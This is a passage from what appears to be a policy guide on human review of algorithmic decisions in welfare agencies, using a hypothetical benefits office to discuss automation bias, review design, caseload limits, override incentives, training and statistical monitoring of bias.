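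Westmark could reverse the rule and open an investigation only if two people agree. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of the wrongful flags on citizens and 40% of those on foreign nationals. Together they would catch 84% and 64%, if their mistakes are independent. If the tool wrongly flags 10% of citizens and 20% of foreign nationals, the rates of wrongful investigation would be 1.6% and 7.2%, down from 4% and 12% with one reviewer. Both rates fall, but the ratio between them rises from 3 to 4.5. Two reviewers would also drop more of the correct flags than one would.

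Only flagged claims reach Mark, so he knows what the tool recommended as soon as a file arrives, even if the score is hidden. To make his first judgment independent, Westmark would have to mix in claims the tool did not flag.

### Forcing a second look

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt quick judgments. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces how designers of AI tools adopted the idea as "cognitive forcing functions", features that make a person stop and think before accepting a suggestion.

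Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the best-known test, in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, only after waiting 30 seconds, or only if they clicked a button.

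When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, 64% of those shown its suggestion right away followed it, compared with 48% of those who had to stop and think. The forced pause raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People who had no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the pause undid only part of the damage from wrong advice.

It also produced no significant gain overall. The averages imply that when the AI was correct, people who had to pause were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who didn't, which cancelled out most of what they gained when the AI was wrong. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the agency is deciding. Westmark might accept losing a few correct referrals to spare innocent claimants, but a child protection office might not.

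Participants did best when the AI was wrong if they used the designs they trusted and liked least, so an agency that chooses its review screen by surveying staff may pick the wrong one. The benefits also went mostly to people who enjoy thinking hard. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strictest designs only in the small share of cases where they are likely to change the decision, which would also limit the time they take.

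Deciding first, waiting and asking for the suggestion did not differ significantly. For an agency, deciding first has the practical advantage of leaving a record. If Mark only waits 30 seconds, nobody can tell whether he spent them reading the payslips. If he enters a provisional decision first, Westmark can later see how often the recommendation changed his mind, in which direction, and about whom.

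### Why explanations don't catch errors

Officials often ask for an explanation of the score, but an explanation can make a flag more convincing without helping them find mistakes. Suppose the screen shows Mark that the tool flagged Ana because she has three employers and her income varies. He can confirm both facts in the file and may then feel that he has verified the flag, although neither fact shows that she failed to declare any income. The explanation for a correct flag on another cleaner with three employers would read exactly the same, so it does not help him tell correct flags from wrongful ones. Because it makes every flag more convincing, it lowers his threshold for accepting them and leaves his sensitivity unchanged.

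This would account for Benk and Miller's finding that adding an explanation produced the largest drop in the threshold. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites research showing that explanations don't reliably stop people from accepting wrong suggestions and sometimes make them accept more. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, expert dermatologists who received an explanation with the AI's advice were no more accurate than those who received the advice alone.

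An explanation is more useful when it includes a claim the reviewer can check against evidence the tool did not use. If Mark reads "Employer B reported €400 that is missing from the March declaration", he knows which payslip to check and may discover that the employer paid in April. An analyst who reads why a targeting system ranked a building as a weapons depot may have no such document to check.

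#### Arguments for both answers

An AI system can present the case for and against instead of explaining its verdict. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 people, who answered difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language and could consult a language model that was right three-quarters of the time. Half of them first read model-written arguments for both possible answers. These participants were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. Overall, they were not significantly more accurate, and the probabilities they assigned to their answers were further from the truth.

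This is probably because a language model can write a plausible argument for a false answer as easily as for a true one. The participants also knew little that would help them judge the arguments. Mark knows more about benefit claims than they knew about contract law, but he would still learn more from a payslip than from a paragraph arguing that Ana's income might be legitimate.

In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched an AI system's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Telling Mark to look into a flag may therefore fail if he starts by assuming it is correct.

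#### Questions and contrary evidence

A reflection machine is a program that gives the reviewer questions instead of answers. Mark's questions might include what else could explain three different monthly incomes, or which fact in the file would change his mind. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that such a program is less likely to cause automation bias than an ordinary recommendation because it gives the reviewer no verdict to defer to.

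They also discuss "defeaters", which are warnings that give the reviewer a reason to doubt a particular output. One kind warns that the data may be unreliable, such as a notice that Employer B's March figures arrived late. The other presents evidence for the opposite conclusion, such as a payslip that matches Ana's declaration. They consider the second kind better suited to countering automation bias. It also comes closest to fixing Mark's problem, because it gives him evidence that distinguishes a wrongful flag from a correct one.

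Their argument is philosophical, and they report no experiment of their own. They concede that reviewers may learn to click through the questions, that too many warnings can overwhelm people, and that neither tool suits decisions someone has to make in seconds. A system can show contrary evidence only if it has that evidence and recognises it as contrary. Westmark's software presumably lacked such evidence about Ana, or failed to recognise it, when it flagged her.

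Mark should have to answer the same questions whether he closes a referral or approves it. Beck and colleagues found that people accept more wrong suggestions when rejecting one takes extra work. Jovchevski and colleagues make a similar point about rules that make officials write a long justification only when they depart from the system's output.

### Hiding group membership

If Mark doesn't know that Ana is foreign, he can't follow a flag for that reason. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people went along with an algorithm more when it predicted a high risk for Black defendants or a low risk for white ones. In the mid-Atlantic bail study, the less skilled judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Both findings suggest that some reviewers would do better knowing less about who the person is.

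In a benefits office, though, the information is hard to remove. Westmark can delete Ana's nationality, name and place of birth, but her documents may include a translated birth certificate or a residence permit. The permit may also affect her eligibility. If so, another official should check it so that Mark does not need to see it.

Hiding nationality does not correct the bias already in the tool, because even-handed review leaves the ratio between the groups unchanged. It can also remove context that a good reviewer would use. Allegheny's screeners said they relied on such context. A Westmark reviewer who knows that a claimant reads the language poorly may recognise a mistake on a form as innocent. Hiding nationality is probably worth trying with reviewers like Mark, but Westmark should test it first. Westmark must also keep each claimant's nationality in a separate record so that it can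 compare errors between the groups.

### Withholding doubtful recommendations

An AI system that can detect when it is likely to be wrong could withhold its recommendation in those cases and leave the decision to the official. This is called selective prediction. Developers often evaluate it by simulation, assuming that people who get no recommendation will decide as they would have without any AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. Each clinician read nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these.

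The clinicians handled the first three cases alone. For the other six, half of them saw all of the AI's predictions. The rest saw a message that the model "defers to you" wherever a prediction was wrong, and in a few places where it was right. These are the results for the predictions that the system would withhold:

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
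| Missed cases, among patients who needed the treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needless treatment, among patients who did not | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought needless treatment back to its level without AI. But clinicians still missed as many cases as those who had seen the wrong predictions, and significantly more than they had missed on their own. On these averages, d′, which measures how well clinicians distinguished patients who had the condition from those who did not, is about 0.75 without AI, 0.10 with wrong predictions and 0.43 with predictions withheld. Withholding predictions restored about half of the lost accuracy on this measure, and it left clinicians slightly more cautious about treating. They may have read a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although all of them had confirmed that they understood it was not.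 Missed cases increased by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

A real system would do worse, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, and no agency has those in advance. The cases without AI always came first, which may also have affected the comparison with clinicians working alone.

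Government officials will also interpret a missing score, and the harm depends on what they take it to mean. A child protection worker who sees no score may assume that the family is safe, and miss a child in danger. In Westmark the same assumption would mostly protect claimants. But a tool trained on few people with irregular pay may be unsure about foreign nationals more often than about citizens. Withholding its doubtful scores would then leave Mark to his own judgment most often in the cases where his prejudice does the most harm. It is simpler not to refer claims that score only just above the cut-off.

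### When a language model summarises the file

All of these designs assume that the reviewer sees the evidence. Increasingly, he reads a language model's summary in place of the file, so he can't disregard the summary and read the file, as he could with a score. If Ana's file has 80 pages and the summary leaves out the letter in which Employer B apologises for paying late, Mark can't correct the omission, however long he waits or however many questions he answers.

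A summary can also be biased against a group without saying anything false. For *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) of the London School of Economics took the case notes of 617 people who received social care from an English council. He made a second version of the notes that changed only the person's gender, and had several language models summarise both. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly, used words such as "disabled" and "complex" more often for men, and tended to play down the same needs in women. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference.

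The study compared wording, so it doesn't show that any woman received less care. But councils allocate care according to need, and a social worker who reads only that a woman manages well despite her limitations has little reason to look for further needs. The social worker would not notice the bias, because she never sees the version in which the same person is a man.

An agency can run this test itself before it buys a summarising tool, by changing the gender or nationality in old files and comparing the summaries. It has to repeat the test for every new version, since Rickman found a large difference between two models of the same generation, and both are now well out of date. It should also check for omissions, for instance by listing the facts that decided each old case and counting how many appear in the summaries for each group. Links from each sentence to its source page would let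 Mark check what a summary contains, but they wouldn't help him find a letter it leaves out.

### A sequence for Westmark

Westmark should hide the AI's recommendation from Mark until he has read the documents and decided. It should also require two independent judgments against a claimant before anyone opens an investigation.

1. The system puts flagged claims in Mark's queue together with some that the tool did not flag, perhaps one for every two flagged claims. It hides the score, the flag and, as far as possible, the claimant's nationality.
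2. Mark reads the original declaration, the payslips and the dates of payment, without an AI summary. He records a provisional decision and the document it rests on.
3. The system shows whether the tool flagged the claim. It names the specific discrepancy, if there is one, and any document or data fault that speaks against the flag. It doesn't show a risk score or a list of general risk factors.
4. Mark makes his final decision and gives a one-sentence reason, whichever way he decides.
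5. If he wanted to investigate before he saw the flag, and the tool had flagged the claim, the investigation goes ahead. If he changed his mind after seeing the flag, or wants to investigate a claim that the tool did not flag, a colleague who has seen neither the flag nor Mark's decision reads the file. The investigation goes ahead only if the colleague also finds grounds for it.

In Ana's case, Mark would find that her payslips match her declaration and provisionally close the claim. The flag would then show him only that her income varies, which he already knows. If the flag still changed his mind, a colleague would have to reach the same conclusion from the documents alone.

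The unflagged claims increase Mark's reading by half, but they keep his first judgment independent and give Westmark a sample of the errors that the tool misses. The colleague reads only the claims where the tool's recommendation may have swayed Mark or where he disagrees with it, which is much less work than having two people read everything. Because Mark can close a claim alone, Ana never needs two people to clear her.

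Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation will lose some correct referrals, because people tend to stick to their first decision. That is acceptable in Westmark, where most flags are wrongful and a missed overpayment costs the city some money. It would be risky at a child protection hotline, where a missed case can mean an injured child. In the randomised trial there, injuries fell when social workers could see the score while they discussed the report. An office with results like that should not hide the score without running another trial.

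The sequence also can't prevent a mistake about foreign nationals that Mark and the tool both make, because their judgments would agree. But it records what he decided before and after he saw the flag. Westmark can calculate H and F for both stages and both groups if it fully checks a random sample of the claims he closed. If Mark already investigates more innocent foreign nationals than innocent citizens in his provisional decisions, the disparity comes from him or from the documents he reads. If the disparity appears only after he has seen the flag, Westmark should change the tool or stop showing him its flags.

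## Giving reviewers time, authority and guidance

Westmark's new sequence works only if Mark has time to read the payslips and can close a claim without getting into trouble. Screen design can't ensure either, because his managers decide how many files he must finish in a day, what happens to him when he is wrong, and what counts as a good reason to disagree with the tool.

### How many minutes each case gets

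Suppose a national benefits office receives 10,000 recommendations a month, and a proper review takes 12 minutes. An officer with 120 hours a month for review can handle 600 cases, so the office needs about 17 officers. If it has five, they can spend an average of only 3.6 minutes on each case.

The five officers could insist on 12 minutes per case, but they would finish 3,000 cases and leave 7,000 waiting. If the office does not allow a backlog, they have to work faster, and agreeing is usually quicker than disagreeing. Suppose an officer can confirm a flag in 2 minutes but needs 12 to reject one, because she has to find the payslip that contradicts it and explain her decision. At an average of 3.6 minutes per case, she can reject at most 16% of flags, even if half of them are wrongful. She also has to choose which claimants get the 12 minutes. If she picks those whose stories sound plausible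 to her, the shortage of time leads to selective adherence.

The office should measure how long a review takes, because tasks differ. In an example from the EDPS, checking that a photo shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. The EDPS also cites aviation research suggesting that time pressure makes people less likely to look for evidence against a computer's answer.

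Safeguards also take time. If the office copied Westmark and added one unflagged claim for every two flagged ones, it would have 15,000 files to read and need 25 officers. Having a second person read a tenth of the flagged claims would require almost two more officers. The office would also need to repeat the calculation once it starts using the tool, because AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automated welfare in eight European countries, found that new systems often change caseworkers' tasks and responsibilities.

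A fraud office that can't afford 25 officers can raise the tool's cut-off and send fewer cases to the officers it has. The office will miss some real errors, but its officers will be able to read the files they get. A jobcentre that has to classify everyone who registers can't reduce its caseload this way.

### Override rates in Poland and Spain

From 2014, Polish jobcentres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, which determined what help they could get. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, written shortly before the system ended in 2019, reports that the score used 24 pieces of information, including age, gender and disability. People in the third profile were offered little help, and the national audit office found that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be put in that group.

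A clerk could refuse the profile the system had calculated. According to early statistics that AlgorithmWatch quotes without naming their source, clerks did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. About 30% of unemployed people were in the third profile, so even if every refusal had moved someone out of it, the clerks would have helped only about 3% of that group. The profiling regulation, *Rozporządzenie w sprawie profilowania pomocy dla bezrobotnego* (2016), also let an office set a new profile if the person's situation changed, but this did not help someone whose first profile was wrong.

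Clerks rarely overrode the profiling, though many jobcentres were dissatisfied with it. In a 2016 labour ministry survey of 327 jobcentres, 45% said profiling did not help them direct support better and 80% wanted the rules changed, according to *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (Flaszyńska, 2020). AlgorithmWatch attributes the few overrides mainly to lack of time, and also to fear of repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

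*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) drew on interviews, documents and statistics, and found that clerks also worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. For example, a clerk had to match each person's account of their main obstacle to finding work with one of 22 set answers, and she could have picked the one that led to the profile she wanted. The official override rate may therefore understate how often clerks changed the result. Workarounds also leave the ministry no record of what the tool got wrong.

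Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in June 2018 that parts of the profiling rules were unconstitutional, and jobcentres stopped assigning profiles in June 2019. Flaszyńska writes that they kept a revised questionnaire as an optional aid, and that staff can now offer any form of help in the employment law. Removing the limits on help probably gave clerks more discretion than an easier override would have, because 88% of jobcentres had considered the list of help allowed for each profile inappropriate. Estonia also has a profiling tool for jobseekers, but it trains its caseworkers and gives them full discretion, according to HECAT, a project on algorithms in employment services. Estonia's example shows that this arrangement is possible, but not that it leads to fairer decisions.

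Override rates are also low in Spain for VioGén, which police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, and RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons use.

| System | Share of recommendations overridden | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Jobseeker profiling, Poland | Just under 1% | Early statistics, quoted by AlgorithmWatch |
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | 3.2% | Agudo and colleagues, 2024 |
| VioGén, Spain | About 5% | External audit, cited by EDPS in 2025 |
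| Bail, mid-Atlantic US city | 12% for release, 54% for detention | Angelova and colleagues, decisions from 2016 to 2020 |

The VioGén figure needs careful interpretation because it does not distinguish between officers raising and lowering a woman's risk level. Raising it may get her more protection, while lowering it may leave her with less.

American judges have much more independence than Polish clerks, which may be one reason they override recommendations so much more often. But nine in ten judges in that city did worse than the algorithm. An agency should therefore make it possible for officials to override recommendations, but it should not treat a high override rate as a success.

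### Why it is safer to agree

An official who overrides a recommendation and turns out to be wrong has to explain why she ignored the system, whereas if she accepts a wrong recommendation, she can say that she followed the system.

Let p be the probability that a flag is wrongful, a the cost to the official of confirming a wrongful flag, and b the cost to her of rejecting a sound one. Rejecting the flag is better for her only if

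p × a > (1 − p) × b, or p > b / (a + b).

If approving a wrongful flag and rejecting a sound one are equally bad for the reviewer, she should reject any flag that is more likely wrong than right. If rejecting a sound flag is nine times as bad for her, she should reject only when she is more than 90% sure the flag is wrong. In a city like Westmark, where perhaps 80% of flags are wrongful, she would then do best to approve every flag she knew nothing more about.

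She could behave this way without any automation bias, knowing exactly how unreliable the tool is, so warning her about that bias would not change these incentives. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish case, argues that earlier research focused on people's cognitive limitations and neglected the conditions they work in.

An agency can reduce b by promising in writing not to punish a well-reasoned override that turns out to be wrong. It can increase a by checking approvals as carefully as overrides. If it wants officials to lean towards one kind of mistake, as a child protection office might, it should tell them so rather than rely on their fear of blame.

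#### The moral crumple zone

Such a promise is worth little if the agency blames the official as soon as a case reaches the newspapers. Madeleine Elish, a researcher whose work EDPS cites, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, while the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame. The Detroit police officers blamed for a false facial recognition match are an example, although they may have made mistakes of their own.

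If Mark has 3.6 minutes for Ana's file and misses a payslip, investigators can truthfully call it human error. But Westmark will learn little unless they also ask how many files he had that day and who set that number. EDPS recommends this kind of investigation and draws a comparison with aviation, where the term "pilot error" often hides poor training, bad procedures or pressure from the airline.

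#### Efficiency targets

Targets can undermine human review even when officials have no reason to fear overriding the system. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were responsible for checking the notices. EDPS says that they had the power and the understanding to override the system, but that internal policies and targets favoured the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. Robodebt's data matching was much simpler than most AI, but the same targets would put the same pressure on someone reviewing an AI recommendation.

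Poland had a different incentive problem, because jobcentres earned bonuses for getting people into work. Flaszyńska writes that this directed their poorly paid staff towards the clients who were easiest to place. A clerk who thought the system had underestimated someone with serious difficulties had little financial reason to spend time on that person.

Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that tools introduced to save time can weaken the scrutiny that oversight depends on. In his research, people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. His article is an opinion piece that describes this research only briefly, so it is weak evidence for how large the effect would be in a government office. Even without that evidence, saving time conflicts with careful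 review, because an agency that buys a tool on the promise that five officers will do the work of 17 has already counted the time for review as a saving.

EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from a study by Sterz and colleagues:

- the system lets the official intervene and override it;
- the official has the information needed to evaluate its decisions;
- the official has agency, which includes being able to override without fear of consequences;
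- the official has "fitting intentions", meaning that they try to prevent unfair or harmful decisions.

Polish clerks met the first condition but often not the third. Robodebt's staff had the power to override, but their targets made the fourth harder to meet. Mark could fail the fourth even with generous deadlines and a supportive manager, because he is prejudiced against foreign nationals. More authority would then let him do more harm, unless Westmark also limits the reasons he can use.

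### Guidance on when to override

After the Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending, Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals who had taken part. The interviewees asked for better guidance on what to look for when deciding whether to override the AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and did not want to challenge its guidelines. When their employer's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the employer first.

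This is a small group of volunteers from hiring and banking, so civil servants may think differently. But if the volunteers are at all typical, an agency can't rely on reviewers to resist a policy they consider unfair, and its written guidance and its managers' praise can strongly influence what reviewers do. If Westmark's guidance promises fairness but its director only congratulates people for recovering money, Mark will conclude that recovering money matters more.

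Guidance should begin by stating how much evidence an official needs and which mistake is worse. Westmark could say that it investigates only when a document points to an overpayment above €200, and that a needless investigation does serious harm. The guidance should then give examples of reasons officials may and may not use.

| Mark's reason | Acceptable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Employer B paid the March wages in April; see payslip 3." | Yes, to close | The tool did not know the payment date |
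| "Employer B's March data arrived late." | Yes, to close | The same fault may affect other claims, so he should also report it |
| "She has three employers and her pay varies." | No, to investigate | The tool has already counted both facts |
| "She sounded honest on the phone." | No, to close | Nobody can check it, and he may find citizens more convincing |
| "Foreign nationals often work for cash." | No, to investigate | It concerns a group and not this claim |

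The third reason is that Mark would be counting the same facts twice, once through the tool's score and once through his own judgment. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest asking how overrides could be based on factors that only people can judge. To override on that basis, Mark needs a list of the information the tool uses. The list isn't enough, though, since the mid-Atlantic judges had one and most still made poor use of the additional facts.

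The guidance should include Westmark's rule that officials give a reason for every decision and name the document that supports it. Otherwise, officials could treat "the tool flagged this claim" as reason enough to investigate someone. If following the rule takes one minute per case, the national office, with 10,000 cases a month, would need another 167 hours a month, or 1.4 officers. Requiring reasons only for overrides would take less time, but it would give busy officials another incentive to agree with the tool.

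No list can cover every situation, so Mark should be able to use an unusual reason if a colleague also finds grounds for it. A second person should also look at decisions that could cause serious harm or would be hard to reverse. According to the EDPS, that person can either review the first official's decision or judge the case separately, as Mark's colleague does in Westmark. This requirement should normally depend on the possible harm, not on whether the official agreed with the tool. Allegheny's child protection hotline has reason to make an exception, because closing a report with a very high score could leave a child in danger.

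Finally, the guidance should name someone who must respond to reports of faults in the tool. The interviews in Snow's study suggest that officials' use of a tool depends partly on whether they have opportunities to modify it. If nobody answers their reports, officials may resort to workarounds like those in Poland.

The professionals asked for guidance, but it may not make their decisions fairer. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people were best at resisting wrong advice when they used the designs they liked least. Westmark should therefore test its guidance on old claims before relying on it.

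### What training can do

Agencies often train reviewers too little. Polish clerks lacked sufficient training, according to the EDPS, and judges and police in the Basque Country who used a tool to assess the risk of partner violence reportedly did too. But these cases don't show that training would have solved the problem. The mid-Atlantic judges were trained in their scoring system, and the Joint Research Centre's warning that an AI might discriminate had no detectable effect on how much people relied on it.

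Training that exposes reviewers to the tool's mistakes is more promising than a general explanation of how it works. EDPS cites research in which people who experienced failures during training showed less automation bias. That research concerned process control, the supervision of industrial systems, so it is uncertain how much such training would help a benefits officer. Spatola also thinks training should address how people make decisions, not just familiarize them with the tool.

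Reviewers could continue the practice on the job, as airport screeners do. Software called Threat Image Projection occasionally adds a fictional weapon or other threat to an X-ray image and immediately tells the screener whether they caught it. Westmark could do the same with seeded cases. If Mark approved a wrongful flag in one of them, he would find out within seconds, whereas a real mistake might take months to come to light, if it ever did.

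Training can make decisions more accurate overall and still increase the ratio of foreign nationals' error rate to citizens', if it mainly helps reviewers catch mistakes about citizens. The practice cases should therefore include many mistakes about foreign nationals, especially the kinds that reviewers tend to miss.

Training should include sound flags too, because a course that shows only wrongful flags may teach people to reject everything. Westmark could train a randomly chosen half of its reviewers first, then give both halves a mixture of sound and wrongful flags three months later. If the trained half reject more wrongful flags in both groups and still approve the sound ones, the city has good reason to train the rest.

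## Monitoring live decisions for bias

Results from a test or a training course go out of date. Mark may catch most wrongful flags in the month after his course but far fewer by the following spring, and a software update may change the mistakes he has to catch. Westmark has to keep measuring real decisions for as long as it uses the tool, and it should decide beforehand which results would make it act.

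### What to record for each claim

Westmark can't calculate anything later from information it didn't keep. For every claim the tool scores, including the ones it doesn't flag, the log should contain:

- the score, the cut-off, the version of the tool and the data it used that day;
- Mark's provisional and final decisions, with his reason and the document it rests on;
- how long he had the file open;
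- the decision of any colleague who read the file;
- what the investigation found, and the result of any appeal.

An analyst can join the log to the separate record of nationality, which Mark can't see. Westmark should keep all of this for longer than the six months the AI Act requires, because an appeal that clears Ana may take a year, and the city needs to connect it to the flag that started her case.

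Agencies can easily forget to record which version of the tool made each recommendation. If a fair version replaces an unfair one in June, an annual average will show a moderate disparity that neither version had. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that US agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they use in official decisions, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. He also proposes a legal test for when an update changes the rule that a system applies. If it does, the agency would have to go through a new public process. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly, which would give agencies a reason to do this work.

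### Five measures and what they can hide

Westmark's plan could look like this. The limits are only a starting point, and the range of 0.80 to 1.25 is one Britain's DWP uses.

| Measure | How often | Who sees it first | When to look closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each group flagged | Monthly | Analyst | Ratio between groups outside 0.80–1.25 |
| Overrides, by group and direction | Monthly | Analyst and review manager | Reviewers clear one group's flags much more often |
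| Minutes per file | Monthly | Review manager and director | Typical time too short to read the documents |
| Errors after review, by group | Every six months | Director and city council | Ratio outside 0.80–1.25, or more errors in any group |
| Drift in data and scores | Weekly, and after each update | Technical staff | Flag rate moves by a fifth without a known cause |

The analyst should work outside the review team and report to the council as well as the director, so that the manager who sets Mark's daily quota is not the only person who knows he spends four minutes on each file. When a result crosses a limit, the analyst has two weeks to explain it. If the analyst cannot explain it by then, it goes to whoever has the power to suspend the tool.

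The share of each group that the tool flags is available immediately, but it doesn't distinguish sound flags from wrongful ones. If the tool flags 20% of citizens and 20% of foreign nationals, the monthly report will show no disparity, even when half of the flags on citizens are sound and only a fifth of those on foreign nationals are.

Override rates don't show whether a reviewer was more lenient or stricter than the tool. Suppose Mark, a reviewer, overrides the tool in 10% of citizens' files and 10% of foreign nationals' files. All his overrides for citizens close a claim the tool had flagged, but half of those for foreign nationals are attempts to open an investigation the tool had not recommended. Comparing only the two rates would make him look even-handed.

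Review time is better evidence of a poor review than of a good one. Nobody can read eight payslips in 40 seconds, but a file may stay open for 12 minutes because the reviewer has left their desk. A reviewer may also spend longer on foreign nationals' files because they are looking for grounds to investigate.

Error rates after review come closest to what Westmark wants to know, but they depend on who decides what counts as an error. The investigator misread the late payment in Ana's file, so the log records her case as a successful referral. The log also contains little about errors in claims that nobody investigated, a problem known as selective labels.

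Drift is a gradual change in the claims, the data or the reviewers that makes earlier tests unreliable. For example, a large cleaning company might start reporting wages a month late. The overall flag rate can stay the same while flags move from citizens to foreign nationals, so Westmark has to track drift by group too.

#### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 flags a year and override 2% of them. In the first office, only 20 flags were wrongful, and reviewers overrode them all. In the second, 600 were wrongful, and reviewers overrode 20 only because those claimants phoned to complain. Both offices report the same override rate, but the second investigated 580 people who were wrongly flagged.

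An agency has to find out which flags were wrong without relying on the reviewers' decisions. It can do this by deciding some real cases again, or by planting cases to which it already knows the answer. Tracking the override rate for another year wouldn't show which flags were wrong.

### Deciding a sample again

In a blind re-examination, a second official decides a random sample of cases from scratch, without seeing the AI recommendation or the first decision. If she re-examined 100 flagged cases from each of the two offices, she would find about 2 wrongful flags in the first office and 60 in the second. The second office's reviewers would have approved 58 of those 60.

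Like Mark's own queue, the sample has to include cases that the tool did not flag. In the earlier test example, Westmark's tool flagged 1,540 of 10,000 claims and missed 100 errors among the other 8,460. Westmark could re-examine one in five flagged claims and one in forty unflagged ones, about 520 files in all, and count each unflagged file forty times when estimating totals. The 212 or so unflagged files would contain only two or three errors, which is enough to estimate roughly how much the tool misses but far too few to compare groups.

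If the second official shares Mark's belief about foreign nationals and cash work, their agreement will prove nothing. She should preferably come from another office and not see the claimant's nationality, and she should settle doubtful facts with outside evidence such as an employer's payroll record. A third official should read some of the same files. If the second and third officials often disagree, Westmark's definition of an error is too vague to judge anyone by.

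### Planting cases with a known answer

Seeded cases, which contain a known mistake, are cheaper and directly test whether reviewers detect it. A handful is enough to identify someone who approves everything, because a reviewer who normally catches 60% of wrongful flags would miss five in a row only about 1% of the time.

Comparing groups takes many more files, nearly 100 for each group if the gap is the same as in the test before deployment. Spread over a year, that is about four files a week for the whole team. Westmark can make the comparison more precise by sending different reviewers the same file with only the nationality changed, so that the versions are equally difficult.

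A seeded case must never affect a real person. Westmark should invent the claimant, because a copy of Ana's file with an altered payslip could lead to an investigator visiting her. The software that sends letters, stops payments and opens investigations should block every seeded case, using a list that reviewers can't see. Someone outside the team should check each week that the block worked and that no seeded case has entered the statistics or the tool's training data. Reviewers should know that seeded cases exist, but not which ones they are.

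Seeded cases test only for mistakes that somebody thought of. If Westmark seeds files with late wages and the tool starts confusing two claimants with the same surname, Mark can score perfectly and still miss the new fault. Re-examining real claims could reveal it. As in training, the seeded cases should also include justified flags.

### How many cases it takes

To compare how often two groups are wrongly pursued, Westmark needs roughly this many people in each group whom it should have left alone:

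n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true wrongful rates in the two groups. The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm when the rates are equal.

In the earlier example of Mark's prejudiced review, the wrongful rates were 4% for citizens and 12% for foreign nationals. For those rates, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.144 / 0.0064, or about 177 people per group. If 5% of claims contain a serious error, Westmark would have to re-examine about 187 claims from each group to find 177 people it should have left alone. At an hour per claim, re-examining both groups would take one officer about three months.

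Telling 5% from 7% takes about 2,200 people per group, because the gap is a quarter of the size and the formula divides by the gap's square. Westmark has only 1,900 foreign nationals who should be left alone, but it has four citizens for every foreign national, so about 1,500 foreign nationals and 6,000 citizens would be enough. No city would re-examine that many files by hand, so Westmark would have to use the ordinary results of its investigations over most of a year and check whether they are trustworthy against the smaller blind sample.

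For smaller groups, even that is impossible. Suppose 60 claimants come from one country, and 57 of them have made no serious error. If Westmark wrongly investigates 12% of those 57 in a year, that is about seven people, compared with about two at the citizens' rate of 4%. A statistical test would miss this threefold disparity roughly half the time. If the rates were 7% and 5%, Westmark would need more than twenty years of data to detect the difference.

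A finding of "no significant difference" therefore means very little for a small group, so Westmark should publish the range of disparities that its data can't rule out. It can combine several years of data, or add data from other cities that use the same tool. It can also create as many seeded cases about a small group as it needs. If the group has only 60 claimants, someone can read every file.

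Running too many tests produces false alarms. If Westmark makes 40 comparisons a month, it should expect about 24 false alarms a year even if nothing is wrong. The analyst should first recheck most alarms with new data. But if she finds a fault that is harming someone, such as a missing month of wages, she shouldn't wait for statistical significance before acting.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its welfare model, Smart Check, for bias more thoroughly than most governments do, but the results still surprised the city when the model went live. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a larger share of those it investigated. It chose a type of model whose scores people can explain and left out gender, nationality and other protected characteristics, though the designers knew that the remaining features could act as proxies for them.

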